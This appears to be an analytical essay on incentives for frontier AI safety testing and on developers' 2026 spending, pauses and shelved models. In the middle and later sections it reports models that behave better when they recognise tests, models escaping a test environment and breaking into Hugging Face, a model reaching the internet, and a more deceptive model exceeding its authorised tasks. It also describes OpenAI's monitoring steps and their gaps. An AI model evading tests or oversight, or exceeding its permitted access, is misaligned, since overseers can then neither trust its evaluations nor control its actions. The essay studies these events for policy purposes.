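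Suppose an evaluator has k customers that pay equal fees. If it fails a doubtful model, it has a chance p of losing that customer. If it passes the model, it has a chance r of losing its licence and therefore all its customers. Looking only at its revenue, the evaluator gains by passing the model if

p > k × r

If r is 5%, an evaluator with three customers gains from leniency whenever it would otherwise have more than a 15% chance of losing the customer. With ten customers, the threshold is 50%, and with twenty or more, leniency never pays. The conflict of interest is therefore worse when there are only a few developers, because each accounts for a large share of the evaluator's income. The threat of losing the licence is also less believable if there are only one or two evaluators, since the regulator would need them to stay in business.

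Better evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random to a randomly selected group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

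The same arrangement could work for AI. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself, which would reduce p to nearly zero. Random assignment is harder with only a few qualified evaluators, and rechecking an AI test takes more skill than repeating a measurement at a chimney. But the result suggests that who pays for a test can affect how much a company invests in passing it honestly.

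Some evaluators avoid a conflict of interest by refusing payment from the developers they test. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has relied mainly on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to their models. This protects its financial independence, but it still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and donations may not grow as quickly as demand for tests. A legal right of access would help such an evaluator more than a larger market for tests would.

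Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. An evaluator who arrives after a model is finished has to rely largely on the records the developer chose to keep.

### What a safety test measures

Even an honest evaluator can reward the wrong investment if the test is poor. One common fault is that scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable. In a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general capability tests into one score and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with general capability. For example, a model may avoid false statements mainly because it knows more. On tests of hazardous knowledge, by contrast, more capable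 models tended to look more dangerous.

A mandate may not change what a developer does if more capable models score higher on the required benchmark. Suppose the law requires a score of 80 and the developer's current model scores 76. The next model, which the developer plans to train anyway, will score 82 because it is more capable. The developer will pass without any extra safety work, and the regulator may conclude that the mandate succeeded.

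The regulator could instead compare each model with others of similar capability. If such models usually score 81, a score of 82 is only one point better than expected. But with only a few developers, the regulator has few models to compare, and an improvement made by all the developers would not show up in the comparison. The regulator could also include older and smaller models, though they may not show what is normal at the frontier.

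The other fault is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it, like a car with a defeat device. In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts, taken from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models are much more capable, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

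If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate can be far lower than its real one. Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 10% of certain situations, but it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those. The evaluator would measure a failure rate of 2%.

| | Dangerous behaviour in real use | Tests the model recognises | Failure rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
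| Original model | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| After real safety work | 5% | 80% | 1% |
| After training that makes tests easier to recognise | 10% | 90% | 1% |

An evaluator can't tell whether a model has become safer or only better at passing the tests. At Volkswagen, people had to write the software that recognised the emissions test. An AI developer could produce a similar result by accident, by repeatedly training a model on situations that resemble its tests. A penalty for deliberate cheating would do little to prevent that.

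Some remedies resemble the tests that exposed Volkswagen. Evaluators can keep their test material secret, make it look more like ordinary work, or examine how a model behaves in real use. Evaluators inside the company, as SAFE proposes, have an advantage here because they could see how the developer trained the model and how it behaves when the company's own staff use it, instead of relying on a short series of tests at the end. They would also be more able to notice if the developer had trained the model on test-like material. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to see things the company's way.

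### A standards body run by developers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The firms it oversees fund it, but it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it.

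Those are the powers an AI body would need most. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Bogen also wants agreed measurements, a way to report failed tests to outsiders, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, developers might change very little even if they pay for many tests.

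The members of an industry body understand the models, and the body could update a test faster than a legislature could. It could also partly solve the problem of going first, since the members would share the cost of working out how to test a new danger. But a few companies would then decide how hard their own test should be. If they set a common pass mark, they could collude as the German carmakers did. They might also choose tests that suited their own models and were expensive for a new company to pass.

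Government supervision would reduce both dangers. The body could develop the tests while a public agency set the pass mark and published the minutes of its meetings. Giving seats to customers and independent researchers would also help, as long as the developers could not outvote them.

Elon Musk, who leads SpaceX's AI business, has suggested that developers test one another's models. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. Competitors have the skill to find faults and, unlike most paid evaluators, a strong reason to look for them. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find and delay a rival's release. If the same few companies test one another every few months, they may eventually learn to go easy on one another in return for the same treatment. An independent referee who could repeat a disputed test would limit both problems. Developers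 would still have to trust competitors with unreleased models, which seems a lot to ask of American and Chinese companies.

Individual developers have also supported particular laws. OpenAI backs FRONTIER, the least prescriptive of the three federal proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. Yet in October a leaked draft showed that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

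That is one critic's reading, and a company may sincerely want a rule it thinks can pass. But the episode is a good reason to judge a developer by the details of the law it supports, because a general call for outside testing commits it to very little.

### Tests run by the government

Microsoft, which did not sign the White House accord, argues in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that the most advanced models should undergo mandatory government tests before release. Developers would still run their own tests and independent evaluators would check them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increased. Governments would set safety standards and make the final decision, but build on methods the industry already uses.

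This proposal avoids some of the conflict of interest, because a government laboratory does not depend on developers for its income. It may also suit Microsoft commercially, because the duty would apply to models that define the frontier and so would cost least for a company whose models are some way behind it. That commercial interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, just as GM's investment in converters didn't make it wrong about catalysts.

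Microsoft also suggests that governments accept one another's test results where their methods are equivalent. Developers would then not have to repeat similar tests in each country, and several small government teams could divide the work. But developers could also take their models to whichever approved government had the easiest test.

The British government has preferred voluntary best practice to a legal duty. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. This gives the institute experience without forcing it to defend a pass mark in court, and developers may share more with a body that can't punish them. But a developer can withdraw its cooperation when testing matters most, and it loses no sales if it ignores the results.

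Governments have invested very different amounts in their ability to test AI models. Britain's institute began in 2023 as a task force with £100 million, while Congress allotted its American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024. SAFE would give the American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, major new powers. The center would need to compete for staff with the companies it tests, which can pay far more.

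If mandated tests are understaffed, developers could quickly face a queue. Suppose a government team can test two models at a time and needs six weeks for each, so it can test about 17 a year. If six developers each submit four models a year, the backlog grows by about seven a year, and developers have a reason to submit unfinished models early to hold a place in the queue. The team could hire more people, test only the models that differ substantially from earlier ones, or accept some results from independent evaluators.

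This problem is manageable because there are few developers. The FDA reviews products from a large and varied industry, whereas an AI regulator might need to examine only a few dozen models a year. In this example, one more team would clear the queue. Developers would also have good reason to support a larger budget for the laboratory that tests their models, since delays are expensive.

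## What each frontier developer has spent, delayed or cut

Developers don't disclose most of what they spend on safety, and none publishes an annual safety budget that outsiders can compare with a competitor's. The public evidence is mainly promises, pauses and scattered estimates, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The same measures for every developer

In the table, "no figure" means that no comparable figure is public, not that the company spends nothing. The last column gives grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its grades cover published policies and practices, not spending.

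| Developer | Safety staff | Computing power for safety | Delays and abandoned releases in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work; no total | No figure | Next model's training delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models paused | C+ |
| OpenAI | About 16 on long-term safety in August 2024, down from about 30; no recent figure | Monitoring costs about 20% of the computing power it covers | Training paused in August and September; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | C+ |
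| Google DeepMind | Main long-term safety team grew 37% in the first part of 2024; no total | No figure | None announced | C |
| Meta | No figure | No figure | None announced | D |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI) | No figure | No figure | None announced | D |
| DeepSeek | No figure | No figure | None announced | D |
| Alibaba | No figure | No figure | None announced | D− |

The staff figures are not really comparable. Anthropic's figure includes people who work on security and comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The OpenAI figures, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave to Fortune, cover only staff working on the dangers of very advanced AI. The Google figure comes from the team itself and is a growth rate without a starting number.

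The table leaves out research output and tests per release because nobody has agreed how to count them. A paper on making models follow instructions might count as safety research at one company and product research at another. A single test could be anything from a set of 50 multiple-choice questions to a month of work by a team of specialists.

The time a company takes to publish its results is easier to measure. In 2025 Google published the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it made the model available. xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. DeepSeek published a detailed safety evaluation of its R1 model eight months after releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI usually published on the day of release, though OpenAI issued no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. A company may test a model long before it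 publishes anything.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety spending of any developer. It said that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and Arbel puts the amount delivered at 1–2%.

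The wording left room for argument because it referred to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 1% of the total after three years, but still about 8% after ten months, when OpenAI closed the team. So 1–2% fell far short on either reading.

OpenAI had not said how it would measure the 20%, when the team would receive it or who would check. Its investors and customers could not easily have noticed the shortfall until former staff talked to journalists.

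### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes the company's first known pause that year. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model built to work on a task for a long time, and the model misbehaved in ways that the tests before its internal release had not caught. The company withdrew access and used the failures to write new tests.

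In a more serious incident the same month, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

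OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which now works in several steps.

1. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every piece of a word) it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine what the model did and how it reasoned.
3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem.
4. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

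By November OpenAI could also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But under the August targets, up to an hour could pass before anyone gave that order. The investigators also rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, which does not always reflect the model's real motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

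OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is the best public figure for safety spending at any frontier developer, but it isn't 20% of the company's total computing power. If monitored work used 30 of every 100 units, monitoring would use another 6. OpenAI also told reporters that it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which gives no amount.

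The new controls did not prevent another escape. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now has no live internet access.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only a month or two longer for their next upgrade.

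Perhaps OpenAI's most important change is in how it decides whether to continue training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so its current documents presumably fall short of them. In November it also said that it reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

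### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In August Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later its chief executive announced a longer delay. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, commits the company to several restrictions.

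- It has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.
- It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

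Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay will slow AI overall very little, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use much of what it has learned once pretraining starts.

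The waiting period is shorter but could matter more, because it applies again to each new model and slows the use of AI to build better AI. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic keeps to it throughout rapid progress, it will delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

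Anthropic has accepted a wait roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. This is what one would expect if competition limits how much a company can do for safety on its own.

These estimates measure only time. Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. If that work prevented a theft, an estimate of two or three days would greatly understate its value. But outsiders can't easily check whether the pause is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause.

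Transferring more than 100 technical staff may prove more valuable than the delay. If each costs Anthropic $1 million a year, the transfer costs about $100 million a year, or 0.15% of the company's annualized revenue of $65 billion in July. But experienced researchers are scarce, and if they had been working on capabilities, the move would also slow that work.

### Did the spending buy safety?

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published one of the few outside assessments of what a developer's safety work achieves. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals.

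METR's best guess was that the claim of low risk was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause serious harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason matters. In it, the risk is the product of three chances: that a model attempts something catastrophic, that it can carry it out, and that the safeguards fail to stop it.

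| | Attempts it | Is able to | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| More capable model, same safeguards | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| More capable model, better safeguards | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

The current model is fairly safe even though its safeguards fail half the time. Once the model becomes more capable, the same safeguards leave twenty times the risk, and the developer has to make them fail one-twentieth as often to keep the risk at its earlier level. A developer could therefore double its safety budget and report a low risk every year while its safeguards fall behind what its models' capabilities require.

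Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on published documents, including the table above, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same top grade.

The review covers Anthropic's position in July, before the company moved staff and delayed training, so it doesn't show that the spending was wasted. It also doesn't show that competitors are safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. A developer that gives outsiders less access will attract fewer critical reviews, regardless of how good its safeguards are.

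### What probably caused each decision

Several causes were usually at work, so the table gives the one or two that seem most important.

| Decision | Likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework | Legal duty | The company wrote it to show how it meets California's and the EU's rules |
| OpenAI's withdrawal of staff access, July | Incident | The model misbehaved in internal use |
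| OpenAI's training pause, August | Incident and the company's own rules | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra would reach OpenAI's highest danger level |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | Incident | A model reached the internet |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own rules and staff | Failed alignment tests, and concerns from researchers |
| Anthropic's delay | The company's own rules | It adopted a stricter standard for training, and says no incident was involved |
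| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Expected regulation | It is a short version of a rule Anthropic wants in law |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators with staff-like access | Expected regulation and recruitment | Amodei proposed them for the whole industry, and says recruits reward good practices |

Only the first of these, a document, clearly resulted from a legal duty. OpenAI distinguishes this framework, which deals with specific legal obligations, from its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law.

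OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* helped cause the August pause. The framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release once a model reaches the "Critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it in September. The model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of such policies. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, however, OpenAI's leaders may reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the rules.

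Staff had some influence too. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) says OpenAI shelved its model after internal researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links the company's growing caution to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says rivals then almost always take more interest in those practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

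Little evidence suggests that customers caused any of these decisions. Investors did not punish Anthropic's delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, a gain of roughly $75 billion for a company worth about $1 trillion. But Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow competitors, and the shares had been volatile, so nobody can say how much of the rise was a reward for caution.

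Developers may also have slowed down out of self-interest. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing a training run frees computing power for customers, although OpenAI had stopped some training for security reasons weeks earlier. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone keeps their place. A company also loses less ground by slowing down when a rival already has. By the time Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI had lost about 25 days of some of its most important training to its two pauses.

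### Why timing can't show that a law worked

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Sixteen days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and tightened its security. The timing alone doesn't show that the law caused these changes, because a lot else happened in the same few weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
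| July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses three intrusions by its own models |
| 20 July | OpenAI reports failures that its tests had missed |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| Early August | Britain's AI Security Institute reports that both companies' models acted without authorisation during its tests |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra may have reached its highest danger level |
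| 18 August | OpenAI announces its pause and new controls |

OpenAI introduced its first restrictions immediately after the break-in, so the incident explains them better than the law does. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because companies had known the enforcement date for two years and could have changed their behaviour before the law took effect. California has also required large developers to report serious incidents since January, which may have encouraged the restrictions indirectly by making it harder to deal with an escape quietly. OpenAI says its measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

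The usual way to measure a law's effect is to compare companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. California's law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, but nearly all the leading developers earn more than that, and a start-up just under the threshold is a poor comparison for OpenAI.

Comparing released and internal models within one company is more promising. OpenAI's governance framework covers models it releases, but only some of the risks from models it uses internally. Suppose the company spent 100 staff-days testing each released model before a law took effect and 160 afterwards, while testing for internal models rose from 40 days to 90. Testing of internal models rose by 50 days without the same legal duty, probably because of incidents and growing capabilities, so the law would account for about 10 of the 60 days added for released models. This method would underestimate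 the law's effect if the company also used tests designed for the law on its internal models.

A regulator could also impose a duty on some developers before others, choosing the first group at random. This would work well with hundreds of companies, but with six developers there are only 20 ways to choose three. If the duty had no effect, there would still be a one in 20 chance that the three chosen companies were the ones that increased their safety spending the most. That result would be suggestive, but any smaller difference would prove very little.

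Both comparisons need figures that developers do not publish. Dated budget papers would also help, because they could show whether managers approved the money to meet a legal duty or to repair a fault.

### Why the developers differ

OpenAI paused first, in August, even though Anthropic could better afford a delay, so financial strength does not explain the order. *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the Brakes"; Liu, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, while Anthropic's revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. Apart from finances, the obvious difference is that OpenAI had just had the more serious incident. Money may still affect how long a company can wait. Anthropic also has new shareholders to satisfy, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how it has been losing allies in the safety movement since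 it went public.

How a developer makes money affects how easily outsiders can see its safety spending and delays. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to their models, so their customers and investors notice when a model is delayed. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could spend heavily on safety without it showing in their accounts, and could delay a model without much effect on their profits. They may well have done both. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported the September call for a slowdown, though more cautiously than the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

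Elon Musk backed the slowdown, but SpaceX's AI division has announced no delay of its own, so his public position is a poor guide to its investment. In February 2025, as xAI, the division promised to finalize its safety framework within three months, but it took about six.

Open weights change which safety work is worth paying for. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use a model, block an account or withdraw the model. DeepSeek can do these things on its own website, but not with copies of its weights on other people's computers, where users can also train away many of the safeguards. OpenAI's spending on monitoring therefore has no real equivalent for an open model. The developer of an open model would need to test more before release, because it can't recall the model afterwards. But it also earns less from that testing, since many of the people who use the model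 pay it nothing.

Chinese developers also answer to a different regulator, which already uses a pass mark. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, applies to services offered to the public in China. A company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The 31 risks listed include political content, discrimination and violations of personal rights, but not models that escape their developers' control. A required pass mark can therefore give a company a strong reason to invest while directing the money away from catastrophic risks.

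How far a developer is from the frontier may matter most. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level, so companies with weaker models have not yet had to make the same decision. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a Chinese developer could have a model with Astra's hacking ability between about February and August 2027. If it publishes the weights without pausing first, that would be evidence that a developer's own rules and its home country's laws matter as well as how dangerous its model is.
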